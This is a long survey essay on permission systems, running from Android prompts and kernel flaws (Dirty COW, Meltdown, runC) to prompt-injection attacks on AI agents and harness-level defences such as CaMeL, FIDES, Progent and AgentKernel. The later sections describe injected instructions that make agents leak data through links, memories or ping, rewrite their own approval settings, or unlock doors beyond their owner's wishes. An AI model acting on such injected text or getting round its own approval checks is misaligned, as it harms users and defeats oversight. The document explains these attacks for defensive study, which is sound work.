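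Android's designers had chosen to ask for permissions only at installation because they expected frequent prompts to make people approve anything. Felt and colleagues found that people dismissed the installation screen too. The screen also appeared before people had used the app, so they couldn't tell which feature needed which permission. Web browsers and Apple's iPhone already asked at the time of use, for example when a website first tried to find the user's location. Android started doing the same in version 6.0, released in 2015, and let people refuse one permission while granting others. Felt and colleagues had advised against offering that choice until people understood permissions better.

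Later evidence suggests that the change helped with some of these problems. In 2015 Primal Wijesekera and colleagues published a field study of 36 people whose Android phones still used installation screens. At least 80 percent would have blocked one or more requests, and overall the participants would have blocked over a third. The installation screens gave them no practical way to do this.

But Android normally asked only the first time an app needed a permission and applied the answer to later uses. Someone might let an app find their location to show a map but not want it to do so in the background. In 2017 Wijesekera and colleagues reported on a program that predicted 131 people's choices from the circumstances of each request. The program was right 96.8 percent of the time and made about a quarter as many errors as asking only at first use. Asking every time would also take circumstances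 into account, but it would bring back habituation. Both studies measured whether apps did what people wanted, not whether the apps were safe.

Felt and colleagues saw more promise in designs that avoid a separate permission prompt. For example, an app could receive a single photo when the user presses a camera button that the operating system controls. The operating system would treat the user's action as both choosing a resource and giving permission to use it, as the Unix shell does when it opens a file for a program.

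Agent permission layers are likely to accumulate broad permissions because narrow ones are hard to choose and maintain. People who must approve many routine actions will probably stop reading the requests. Approval should work better when it is rare or follows directly from something the user does anyway, such as choosing a file.

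## 2009 to 2026: flaws in the kernel itself

User IDs, Linux capabilities, SELinux labels and Android permissions only work if the kernel enforces them correctly. Designers who relied on them assumed that attackers would seldom have a usable kernel flaw. Researchers have since found usable flaws in kernels, in the processors they run on and in the privileged programs around them. In 2009 one team proved a small kernel correct. In 2026 AI tools began finding flaws in large kernels much faster than people had.

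### What a kernel flaw gives an attacker

The kernel keeps its records of who may do what in its own memory, and its permission checks rely on those records. An attacker who can change that memory can get past the checks by setting a process's user ID to root's or turning SELinux off, much as the Air Force testers edited the record of their identity on Multics. Splitting a program gives limited protection against this, because even OpenSSH's unprivileged worker makes system calls, and any of these could reach faulty kernel code.

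Containers have the same weakness. A container is a group of processes that the kernel gives a private view of the machine, with its own files, process list and network addresses. But all containers on a machine share the same kernel, so an attacker who takes over the kernel from inside one container controls all the others.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a smaller program called a hypervisor shares the physical machine among several virtual machines. An attacker who takes over one virtual machine's kernel still needs another flaw to escape it, either in the hypervisor or in the software that imitates disks, network cards and other devices. The interface these present to the virtual machine is usually much smaller than the few hundred system calls of a full kernel, but it has flaws too. VENOM, disclosed in 2015, was a buffer overflow in code that imitated a floppy disk drive.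 It could let an attacker escape a virtual machine, and it had gone unnoticed since 2004.

### A race in the kernel's memory code

Dirty COW, which became public in October 2016, was a check-to-use race inside Linux. To save memory, Linux lets processes share one copy of a file's contents. When a process changes contents it may read but not alter on disk, the kernel makes a private copy and applies the change there. This is called "copy on write", the "COW" in the flaw's name.

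The kernel did this in several steps. Between those steps, another thread of the same process could make the kernel discard the private copy. The kernel then continued as if the copy still existed and wrote to the shared original. An ordinary user could therefore alter files they were only allowed to read, including programs that run as root.

The flaw had been in Linux for about nine years. In his note on the 2016 repair, Linus Torvalds wrote that he had tried to fix the underlying bug eleven years earlier, "badly", and that another change had undone that fix because the fix caused problems on IBM mainframes. The race had seemed purely theoretical then, but later changes to Linux made it easier to trigger. The 2016 repair made the kernel record whether it had made the copy. A year later, researchers found that the repair had missed a case involving large blocks of memory.

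As Watson had warned, moving checks into the kernel does not rule out races. Dirty COW shows that kernel developers have to protect every step from races, including steps in code they don't think of as a permission check.

### A processor that worked ahead

Meltdown, disclosed in January 2018, exploited a flaw in processors rather than a mistake in the kernel's code. To make system calls faster, operating systems had long mapped the kernel's memory into every process and marked it as off limits to user-mode code. The designers assumed that the processor would enforce this restriction.

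Modern processors save time by starting later instructions before earlier ones finish, and they discard the results if the later ones should not have run. On most Intel processors of the time, these early instructions could briefly use a forbidden value before the processor blocked the access. The processor discarded the results but left traces in its cache, a small store of recently used data. A program could work out the value from those traces and so read the kernel's memory, including other programs' data.

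The processor had followed its documented rules, since it never officially gave the program the forbidden value. But those rules did not cover what a program could learn from timing. The Air Force had found a simpler hardware error in Multics, where the processor skipped a check.

Operating system developers responded by removing nearly all of the kernel's memory from each process's map, which slowed programs that make many system calls. Intel later changed the hardware.

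Meltdown let a program in one container read data from others on the same machine. A program in a fully virtualized machine could use it to read only that machine's own memory. Foreshadow, a related group of flaws announced in August 2018, could also expose one virtual machine's data to another. A hypervisor gives attackers less software to attack than a shared kernel does, but its isolation still depends on the processor.

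### A container that could rewrite its manager

RunC starts containers for Docker, Kubernetes and other common container systems. In February 2019, runC maintainer Sarai announced a flaw that let a container break out to the host machine (*CVE-2019-5736*, 2019). Canonical's *CVE-2019-5736* (2019) attributes it to mishandled file descriptors. When runC entered a container to start a program, it brought a reference to its own program file on the host. A malicious container could use that reference to overwrite the file, and the altered program would then run as root on the host.

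The attack worked only if someone started a container from an image the attacker controlled, or ran a command in a container the attacker had already altered. The fix made runC run from a protected copy of itself. Containers whose root account mapped to an ordinary user on the host were already safe, because that user didn't have permission to change runC.

The kernel's checks worked as designed here. The mistake resembled the problem with inherited open files that Bishop had warned about. RunC was outside the kernel, but containers depended on it for isolation, so it was part of the trusted computing base.

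### Counting kernel flaws

Three cases are too few to show which kinds of flaw are common. *Linux kernel vulnerabilities* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2011) covers 141 flaws found in Linux between January 2010 and March 2011. It classifies each by the programming mistake behind it and by what an attacker could do with it. A few had more than one effect.

| Effect | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Crashing or stalling the machine | 60 |
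| Revealing data from the kernel | 37 |
| Corrupting the kernel's memory | 32 |
| Breaking a security rule directly | 16 |
| Other | 2 |

The most common mistake, with 29 cases, was using memory without first clearing it, which usually leaked its previous contents. Another 17 flaws were missing permission checks. About two thirds of all the flaws were in drivers and other optional modules rather than the core kernel, but Linux runs these modules with the kernel's full authority too.

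The researchers also examined nine tools for protecting kernels and found that each addressed only a small subset of the flaws. Some tools blocked one way of exploiting a flaw but left others open. For example, a tool may stop attackers from running their own code in the kernel, but an attacker who can corrupt memory might only need to change a user ID. They found no effective tool for what they called semantic flaws, where the code breaks a security rule without misusing memory. If a programmer forgets to check that the caller owns a file before changing its permissions, a tool can't detect the omission unless someone has specified the rule.

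*The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) took 115 Linux flaws rated critical and judged what each would have allowed in a system built around a microkernel. Linux is a monolithic kernel, meaning that its file systems, network code and drivers all run in kernel mode. A microkernel keeps only a few basic functions in kernel mode and runs the rest as separate processes, each with limited authority.

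According to the study quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Study Argues Monolithic OS Design Leads To Critical Exploits*, a microkernel design alone would have eliminated 29 percent of critical Linux flaws. If the microkernel had also been proved correct, about 40 percent would have disappeared, 17 percent would have become minor, 39 percent would have remained somewhat serious and 4 percent would still have been critical.

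These figures are judgments about a system that nobody had built. A microkernel system with all of Linux's features would have flaws of its own, perhaps in the messages between its parts, and a list of Linux flaws can't include them. Heiser helped create seL4, the verified microkernel that the study uses as its example, so he had an interest in the result. Bernstein's objection to least privilege also applies, because an attacker who takes over a separate file system process can still damage every file it manages.

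The general conclusion is still credible, though the exact percentages are less so. A bug in a sound driver can do less harm if the driver can't change the rest of the kernel. Chen, Mao and colleagues found that most flaws were outside the core, which suggests that this restriction would often matter.

### What the seL4 proof covers

In 2009 a research team in Australia produced seL4, a kernel small enough for the complete analysis that Anderson had required. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. Like KeyKOS, it controls access with capabilities.

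Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) wrote an exact description of how the seL4 kernel should behave and proved that its C code always follows it. A computer program checked every step of the proof. The proof rules out crashes, buffer overflows and similar errors in the verified code, whatever programs run on top of it. It covers every possible input, while testing covers only the cases someone tried.

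According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, the proof covered 7,500 lines of C and was about 200,000 lines long. The team did not verify the assembly code or the 1,200 lines that start the machine. Designing, writing, documenting and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years. That included new research and tools, so a second kernel of the same size should take less work.

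Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* puts the Linux kernel at 40 million lines of code. At seL4's ratio of proof to code, a proof for all of it would take more than a billion lines. No single machine uses most of that code, but even a small part of it is far larger than seL4.

Klein and colleagues' proof in *seL4* assumes that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the boot code are correct. They advertised "0 bugs" on a slide in their 2009 presentation, with the footnote "conditions apply". In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a later proof that the compiled program matches the C code, which removes the assumption about the compiler. They also proved that the kernel enforces its access rules.

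The seL4 proof still assumed that the hardware behaved correctly, and Meltdown showed that some Intel processors did not. On those processors, seL4 needed a repair similar to the one for Linux, even though its C code behaved as proved.

The proof doesn't cover the programs that run on seL4 either. According to the seL4 project's white paper, the kernel can run Linux in a virtual machine. This is a practical way to keep existing software, and it can stop an attacker who takes over Linux from reaching other parts of the system. But the attacker would still control everything inside the virtual machine, so owners have to decide in advance what to keep out of it.

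### The 2026 surge

The safety of most machines therefore still depends on large unverified kernels and on how easily attackers can find their flaws. In November 2026 the number of software flaws recorded that year passed 100,000. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that this was more than double the total for 2025. It also cites the security firm VulnCheck, which says researchers found most of the flaws with the help of AI. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that attackers had exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4 percent, a share that VulnCheck describes as stable.

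These totals cover all kinds of software, but operating systems account for part of the increase. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October 2026 than in all of 2020, its previous record year. The article attributes the number discovered to language models. Attackers were already using only one of the flaws. *Microsoft just broke its October Patch Tuesday record again* (Huculak, 2026) counts 1,102 of the fixes in Windows, though not all were in its kernel.

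Linux followed a similar pattern. The Russian news report *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026) gives figures from Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel. Developers fixed an average of about 500 recorded flaws in each release from 6.9 to 6.19, more than 1,000 in version 7.0 and more than 1,500 in version 7.2. These are repairs, many of them to old code, so the increase doesn't mean that new versions are worse.

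Changes in counting make it hard to compare these numbers with older ones. In July 2026 the Linux team published 432 flaws in two days, about three times as many as Chen, Mao and colleagues studied from a fifteen-month period. But SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) explains that the team can record a flaw for any fix that affects secrecy, integrity or availability. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* notes that Linux began numbering thousands of such fixes in 2024. That change can't explain the jump during 2026, but it means many of the recorded flaws may be of little use to an attacker.

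AI's role is also less certain than headlines suggest, because records often omit how a flaw was found. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) could attribute only 1,061 flaws to AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, which is about the same as the share for all flaws. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes the rise in published flaws partly to organizations clearing backlogs of unpublished reports and to closer scrutiny of open-source projects that few people had examined before.

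If the share of flaws that are exploited stays at 1.4 percent while the number of flaws doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by only 37 percent in a year when recorded flaws rose by 105 percent. Both measures may be too low for the newest flaws, because attackers have had little time to use them. According to Cornelißen, the median time between publication and exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

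Kernel flaws were probably never scarce. Dirty COW stayed in one of the world's most widely used kernels for nine years, and the flaws fixed in 2026 include many old ones. Systems full of flaws had some protection because finding the flaws took skilled people a lot of time, but AI has made that protection much weaker.

The long-term effect could still be good. Researchers at Cisco Talos, the security group whose figures Hinton reports, expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code. Each patch removes a flaw that attackers could use, but only once owners install it. Until then, the patch can show attackers where to look. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that the company's threat researchers think attackers may be using AI to analyze patches, because this is easier than finding unknown flaws. AI may therefore make quickly updated machines safer and neglected ones more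 vulnerable.

A sandbox that shares the host's kernel probably won't contain an agent that can reach a flaw in that kernel, however good the permission layer's rules are. Using a virtual machine and installing security updates promptly should contain the agent more reliably, especially if it can look for flaws itself.

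## 2022 to 2025: AI agents as confused deputies

The first attacks on AI agents misused permissions that the agents already held, just as a Tymshare user had misused the compiler's permissions in Hardy's story. The attacks did not need a flaw in a kernel or a sandbox. Developers had given models tools before working out whose instructions the models should follow.

### Tools before boundaries

In September 2022 Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore the request and output a taunt instead, and the model followed it. The next day the software developer Simon Willison named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). The name recalls SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers prevent that by sending the command and the text to the database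 separately. In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". Models still can't reliably separate instructions from data.

Little was at stake in the early prompt injection attacks. Willison linked to a report of one, *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022). A bot that only posts messages can do little more than embarrass its owner.

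The first defences added more text to the prompt. Goodside tried warning the model that the passage might contain directions meant to trick it. Companies also filtered what users typed. Many people proposed having another model look for attacks, but Willison argued that same month that more AI can't solve AI security problems. A model that screens text has to read it, so the text can mislead that model too.

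Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, companies were connecting models to web search, email and other services. Until then, the attacker was usually the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that these connections made possible what they called indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker leaves text where the model will read it, such as on a web page or in an email, without ever using the application.

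The researchers built a mock assistant that could search the web, read and send email, look up contacts and keep notes. All its tools returned prepared content, so nothing reached a real system. One incoming email made the assistant read the user's contacts and forward the email to them, so the message could spread from one assistant to the next like a computer worm. In another test, the assistant saved an injected instruction in its notes. After they reset the assistant, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the notes, and then it followed the instruction again.

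The researchers also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Its filter ended the conversation if a user typed certain well-known trick prompts, but Bing Chat obeyed such prompts when they came from a page. Greshake and colleagues reported examples rather than success rates, so the study shows that these attacks were possible but not how often they would work. Their attack on a code-completion tool worked much less well in larger programs.

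Warnings and input filters were the main defences in 2022 and 2023. Developers have since trained models to resist injected instructions and added checks outside the model, but they were slower to limit what agents could do. Christodorescu and colleagues wrote that an agent typically has access to all its tools, whatever the task. They quote OpenAI's advice to enable only the connectors (links to outside services) needed for the current task, which leaves users to apply least privilege themselves.

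### The compiler and the email assistant

The forwarded email follows the pattern of Hardy's case closely.

| Element | Tymshare's compiler | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Authority that comes with the job | The staff's license to write in SYSX | The owner's grant of access to mail and contacts |
| Authority of the person asking | The user's right to write their own files | The sender's right to deliver a message |
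| What the stranger names | The billing file | The owner's contacts |
| Check that passes | The compiler may write in SYSX | The assistant may read contacts and send mail |
| Who chooses the action | The compiler's programmers | The stranger |

In both cases the access check worked as designed. The deputy was allowed to do what it did, and the check did not depend on who had asked it to.

Tymshare's eventual repair let the compiler open the debugging file with the user's authority alone. An assistant could likewise carry out a sender's request with only the sender's rights. A stranger's request for the owner's contacts would then fail, because the stranger has no right to read them. Felt, Wang and colleagues proposed a similar defense for Android, which reduced a deputy's permissions to those it shared with the requesting app. But Android can identify the app that sent a request. A model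 receives the owner's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of text, and the harness usually has no reliable record of which sentence led to which tool call.

The cases differ in who chose the action. Tymshare's user supplied only a file name, where the compiler expected one, and the compiler's code determined that it would write debugging output to that file. The sender of the email also supplied the action. A programmer could have checked every place where the compiler wrote a file, though the work would have been tedious. Nobody can check an assistant this way, because a new email can lead to a combination of tool calls that no programmer wrote down.

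Christodorescu and colleagues compare several agent attacks to a buffer overflow that lets an attacker run code inside the victim's program. This comparison conveys how freely the attacker can choose the action better than Hardy's story does, but Hardy's story better explains why the action succeeds. It also suggests giving the agent less authority, a repair that doesn't depend on the model.

Capabilities would help most when the request makes clear which rights the assistant needs. If the owner asks for a summary of one email, the harness could give the assistant only the right to read that email, so an injected request to forward it would fail. But if the owner asks the assistant to reply to any email that needs an answer, it must be able to write to people the owner has not listed.

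*Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, tells a version of Hardy's story that is closer to this harder case. In Hardy's own account, the compiler never needed the billing file, but in the slides it has to update the file to record how much processor time each user consumed, so nobody can protect the file by removing the compiler's write access.

### Four attacks on deployed agents

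Christodorescu and colleagues analyze eleven real attacks on agents and name the security principles each violated. Four of the attacks show different ways an agent's authority can go wrong.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works with a user's email and documents, leaked private data through a link. An attacker could send the user a message containing hidden instructions. When the user asked Copilot to summarize the message, Copilot searched for sensitive information, encoded it invisibly and put it in a harmless-looking link. The data reached the attacker when the user clicked. The researchers count violations of three principles:

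- least privilege
- complete mediation, because nothing verified that the user had authorized each step
- secure information flow, which requires that sensitive data not reach untrusted places

They recommend blocking hidden data in links and requiring approval whenever the agent accesses sensitive data, but they expect both measures to be incomplete. The approval rule would also make an email assistant prompt its users constantly, because the assistant reads private data in almost every task. Android's designers feared that people would approve such constant prompts without reading them.

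A flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app let an attack continue after the conversation in which it began. A document or website could plant instructions in the app's "Memories", where ChatGPT stores information about the user. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the data. Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated the same kind of persistence with their mock assistant's notes.

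Christodorescu and colleagues class this as both tampering with the trusted computing base, since the agent presumably trusts its memories, and a failure of information flow. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, adds that the app had too much privilege because it could contact any server at any time. They suggest asking users before storing a memory and not loading images from untrusted sources. ChatGPT's fix checks which addresses the app may connect to, which makes it harder to send data out but does not by itself prevent anyone from planting a false memory.

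Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, could edit its own settings file, which listed the commands it could run without approval and the outside tool servers it used. An injected instruction could make Amp add to either list and then run an attacker's code on the developer's machine. This violated secure information flow. It also violated Anderson's first requirement for a reference monitor, that it be tamper-proof, because Amp could rewrite the approval rules that governed it.

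The proposed repair is to prevent the agent from changing the settings file and require a person to approve any edit. Of the repairs for these four attacks, this one depends least on judging text, because an operating system can block the agent's writes to a file regardless of the agent's reason for making them.

Claude Code asked for approval before running many shell commands that could send data to unknown sites, but its developers mistakenly exempted ping. Ping looks up a computer's name over the network before contacting it, and the name can carry data to whoever runs the server that answers the lookup. Instructions hidden in a code file could therefore make Claude Code read secret keys and leak them without asking for approval.

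The researchers cite least privilege and secure information flow, and would let such commands contact only trusted or user-approved addresses. Ping needs only one narrow Linux capability, so Linux's division of privileges would not have revealed the problem. Capabilities reflect what a command can do to the machine, not what it can disclose. Anyone who writes a list of harmless commands has to foresee side effects like this one, much as the Janus developers had to foresee every indirect route to a file.

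### What the eleven attacks had in common

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the clearest count of the violated principles. Every attack violated at least two.

| Principle | Attacks that violated it |
|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 |
| Complete mediation | 3 |
| Tamper resistance of the trusted computing base | 2 |
| Allowing for human error | 2 |

Some of these numbers are debatable. The follow-up describes the ChatGPT memory flaw as a violation of least privilege, but its table doesn't count it as one. In discussing an attack on the code editor Cursor, Christodorescu and colleagues also list violations of complete mediation and tamper resistance, which the table omits. The table also doesn't count that attack under human error, although it worked only if the developer had turned off confirmations.

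The result for information flow is firmer, but it depends partly on a broad definition. The researchers define the principle mainly as keeping secrets from leaking, but they also apply it when an agent accepts instructions from an unknown source, which nearly always happens in an attack that starts with injected text.

The low count for complete mediation is more informative. In most of the attacks, either no check covered the action or the agent was allowed to perform it, so attackers did not have to bypass a check. This is what one would expect of a confused deputy.

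Narrower permissions would have prevented or limited about half of the attacks. But one of the others led OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, to copy personal details from a site where the user was logged in and paste them into an attacker's page. Opening pages, copying and pasting are ordinary parts of a browser agent's work, so stopping that attack required a rule about where the copied data could go.

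In two other attacks, older software caused the harm by acting on a model's output without checking it. DeepSeek's website ran a script that its model had produced, which let an attacker take over the user's account. Some command-line tools printed a model's output without removing hidden control codes, and the terminal executed them. Web and terminal programmers already knew about both kinds of flaw. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that many agent vulnerabilities are of kinds long known from earlier systems.

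Christodorescu and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate a variety of flaws, so the counts don't measure how common each kind of flaw is among agents in general.

### Tokens that pass through a tool server

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside services. A tool server offers the agent tools and may call other services to carry out the work. It often authorizes these calls with an access token, a string that a service issues after the user consents. The token's scopes define what it permits, and its audience is the service it is meant for.

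Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a confused deputy that involves no model. Suppose a tool server connects many applications to a calendar service using a single ID. Once a user has approved that ID, the calendar service stops showing them a consent screen. If the tool server lets anyone register a new application, an attacker can register one and lure the user into opening a link that requests access for it. The request carries the approved ID, so the calendar service skips the consent screen. The attacker then gets the user's access, even though the user approved only the tool server and not the attacker's application.

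The tool server can fix this by asking the user to approve each application before contacting the calendar service. Its consent page must name the application, the permissions requested and the address that will receive the access. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires servers that use a single ID in this way to get the user's consent for each self-registered application.

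The protocol also forbids token passthrough, in which a tool server accepts a token that was not issued for it and forwards the token to another service. The other service may assume that the tool server has checked the request, and its logs may attribute the request to the wrong party. Someone with a stolen token could also use the server to extract data. A tool server must accept only tokens issued for itself and get a separate token for each service it calls.

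Passing a broad token along recreates ambient authority because the token grants a right without naming the object, whereas a capability in Hardy's sense does both. Suppose a token covers every file in a company's file store, and a user asks an agent for a board presentation. The agent supplies the file's name separately, as text. If a planted instruction makes it name the payroll file instead, the file store returns that file because the token covers it too. The same error can occur at each additional server that receives the token.

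Restricting each token to one server solves part of this problem. Since its June 2025 revision, the Model Context Protocol (2025) has required applications to specify which server a token is for (its "audience"), so a token for the file store will not work at the calendar. But that token may still cover every file in the store, and the audience rules do not check whether the model had a good reason to call the server.

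The protocol's advice on scopes is less strict. The November revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) says applications should request only the scopes they need, but if the server doesn't specify which are needed, they should request all the scopes it lists. The stated reason is that general-purpose applications rarely have enough information to choose, and the user can decide on the consent screen. The Android studies suggest that few users will do so carefully. The protocol's own security guide calls listing every possible scope a common mistake. It recommends starting with low-risk permissions and requesting more when an operation needs them.

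The protocol also leaves authorization optional. Tool servers that run on the user's machine should take their credentials from the environment, the same inherited settings that Bishop warned setuid programmers about. According to the security guide, these servers run with the same privileges as the application that starts them, so their authority is ambient unless someone adds a sandbox.

A full capability would be hard to pass through a model. Tool servers sometimes issue a handle, such as a shopping cart's ID, which the model later passes back as an ordinary tool argument. The security guide forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as proof of who is calling, because an attacker might obtain or guess it. It recommends tying each handle to a user. Unix can rely on possession of a file descriptor because the kernel keeps the real reference. A developer applying Hardy's repair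 to an agent would similarly have to keep the real reference in the harness and give the model only a label for it.

The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which oversees the protocol, writes that the July 2026 revision turned lessons from confused deputy failures into "non-negotiable requirements", but developers still have to implement them. Glama's *ADR-005*, a design record for a tool server that connects agents to the file-sharing software Nextcloud, states that the server had been passing its own tokens directly to Nextcloud. The developers planned to remove every such path, but their default design uses tokens that are valid for both the tool server and Nextcloud, so a thief could still use a stolen token at either.

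## 2025 to 2026: permission checks outside the model

Restricting a token to one server does not help that server distinguish the owner's request from a stranger's, because both arrive as the same kind of tool call. From 2025, researchers built checks that also consider where the call's data came from or what the user's task requires. These checks run in the harness or the operating system, where injected text can't override them. Most adapt an idea that operating systems had used for decades.

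### CaMeL: a plan made before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, divides the agent's work between two models. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a program that fixes the order of the tool calls. A quarantined model reads untrusted material but has no tools. Willison proposed this "dual LLM" pattern in 2023. It resembles OpenSSH's split between a monitor and a worker that handles network traffic.

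Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asks the agent to give his daughter access to the front door and says that her ID is in a recent message. CaMeL handles the request like this:

1. The privileged model writes a program from the owner's sentence alone. The program reads the messages, finds the ID and grants access to that ID.
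2. The program calls the tool that reads messages.
3. The quarantined model picks out the ID from the text.
4. The program passes the ID to the tool that grants access.

A guest's message might tell the agent to open the door immediately, but the program has no step for that, and the model that reads the message can't add one. However, when the researchers added text to the message supplying an attacker's ID, the program granted the attacker access. The injected text could not change which tools ran, but it changed what one of them acted on, which is also how Hardy's compiler failed.

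CaMeL has a second protection for such cases. It attaches labels called capabilities to each value. These record where the value came from and who may receive it, whereas Hardy's capabilities grant access to a resource. A policy can then block a call whose arguments have the wrong source. In the smart home, a policy could accept an ID only from a message the daughter sent. Someone would have to write that rule, and the message tool would have to identify senders reliably. A simpler rule that blocked every ID found in a message would also block what the owner asked for.

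### FIDES: labels that follow the data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft system called FIDES that makes such labels the main defense. Information-flow control labels data by its origin or secrecy and restricts where the data may go. In FIDES, one label records whether the data is trusted, and another can list the people who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were, and

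readers of the result = readers of the first ∩ readers of the second

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. The rule for trust is the same precaution as the effective ring in Multics.

Before a tool runs, the harness can apply two rules. A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if everything that led to it is trusted. Data may go only to people allowed to read it.

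With labels alone, an agent could do very little after reading its first email. Nobody can tell which part of a model's input affected its output, so everything the model produced afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted content in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. The model can call a tool to send the variable's contents to Ana without reading them. If Ana needs a summary, a separate model without tools writes one and puts it in another variable.

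Some tasks require the agent to react to what it finds. A user might ask it to check the latest three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. FIDES can limit the isolated model's answer to yes or no. An attacker may be able to change that answer, but one bit is too little to carry an instruction. The isolated model then extracts the date and participants into a variable, and the main model passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

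The guarantee covers data that the agent passes along directly. Someone who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something about the data behind those choices. Costa and colleagues accepted this because preventing it would rule out most useful sequences of actions.

### Progent: a list of permitted calls for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies least privilege to individual tool calls. A Progent policy lists the tools an agent may use and the arguments it may give them. For example, a rule can permit Slack messages to one person only. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers.

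Writing a separate policy for every request would be impractical, so a language model drafts one from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An injected instruction might persuade this model to add a permission. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare the old policy with the new one. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a change takes effect automatically only when

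A(new) ⊆ A(old)

Any other change needs approval. A Unix process follows a similar rule when it gives up root's authority for good.

Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice.

| What the agent learns | Change to the policy | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Allow a search for that one email | Not needed in the automatic settings |
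| The email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to Slack | Add three tools for reading email and using Slack | Needed |
| The user's Slack name | Allow Slack messages to that name only | Not needed |
| A recent email says to forward the inbox to a stranger | Add the tool that sends email, if the drafting model is fooled | Needed |

The second and fourth changes both start with text in an email, and both add permissions. The solver can detect this, but it can't determine which one the user wants, so whoever approves the changes has to decide.

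### SEAgent: forbidden paths between tools

Under mandatory access control, a central policy applies to every program, and users can't loosen it. SELinux is the best-known example on Linux. Ji and colleagues modeled their system, SEAgent, on SELinux. They label each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how much harm it could do, and whether its output is trustworthy or private. They also label agents and databases.

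While the agents work, SEAgent keeps a graph of which ones have passed information to which others and checks it for forbidden paths. One rule blocks any path from a tool that returns unfiltered outside content to a tool that can make a moderately or highly sensitive change, no matter how many steps lie between them.

The graph helps most when several agents work together. In one case, a web search agent from an outside supplier contained hidden instructions to ask the household's smart lock agent to unlock the front door. The lock agent had permission to unlock the door and would have complied, but SEAgent blocked the action because the path began at an unverified agent. Felt, Wang and colleagues had proposed a similar check for Android.

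SEAgent is more permissive than SELinux in two respects. It allows any action that no rule covers, which goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. Some rules also leave the decision to the user, who can choose to always allow that pattern. SEAgent then adds a permanent exception, so the policy isn't fully mandatory.

### From a tool call to the kernel

CaMeL, FIDES, Progent and SEAgent all make their decisions about tool calls, but a tool may do something its name and arguments don't reveal. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, propose a system that turns a decision about a call into limits that the operating system's kernel enforces:

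1. Fixed rules check the call against what the agent and the tool are allowed to do.
2. If the call is ambiguous or could have serious effects, a language model judges whether it fits the user's goal. It may refer the decision to a person.
3. AgentKernel draws up a list of the files and network addresses the tool may use.
4. A privileged background program loads the list into the Linux kernel before the tool starts. It uses eBPF, a feature for running small, restricted programs inside the kernel.
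5. The limits apply to the tool and every program it starts. Afterwards, AgentKernel compares what happened with what the agent had planned.

When the developer, the operator and the current context each set limits, the agent gets only the permissions that all three allow:

effective permissions = developer's ∩ operator's ∩ context's

This would stop a malicious tool that passed the first check and then tried to open a different file. But the kernel doesn't check whether the list itself is safe, so if the model in the second step wrongly approves an attacker's address, the kernel will let the tool connect to it. Zou and colleagues also write that the background program pauses any process that breaks the limits. Depending on where in the kernel the check runs, this may prevent the first forbidden access or only later ones. Watson's attacks on system-call wrappers depended on similar timing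 details.

AgentKernel also relies on the agent having no other way to reach its models, tools and storage. A spare password in a file could let the agent bypass it. Zou and colleagues support the design with a detailed security argument instead of benchmark results, and leave formal proofs to later work.

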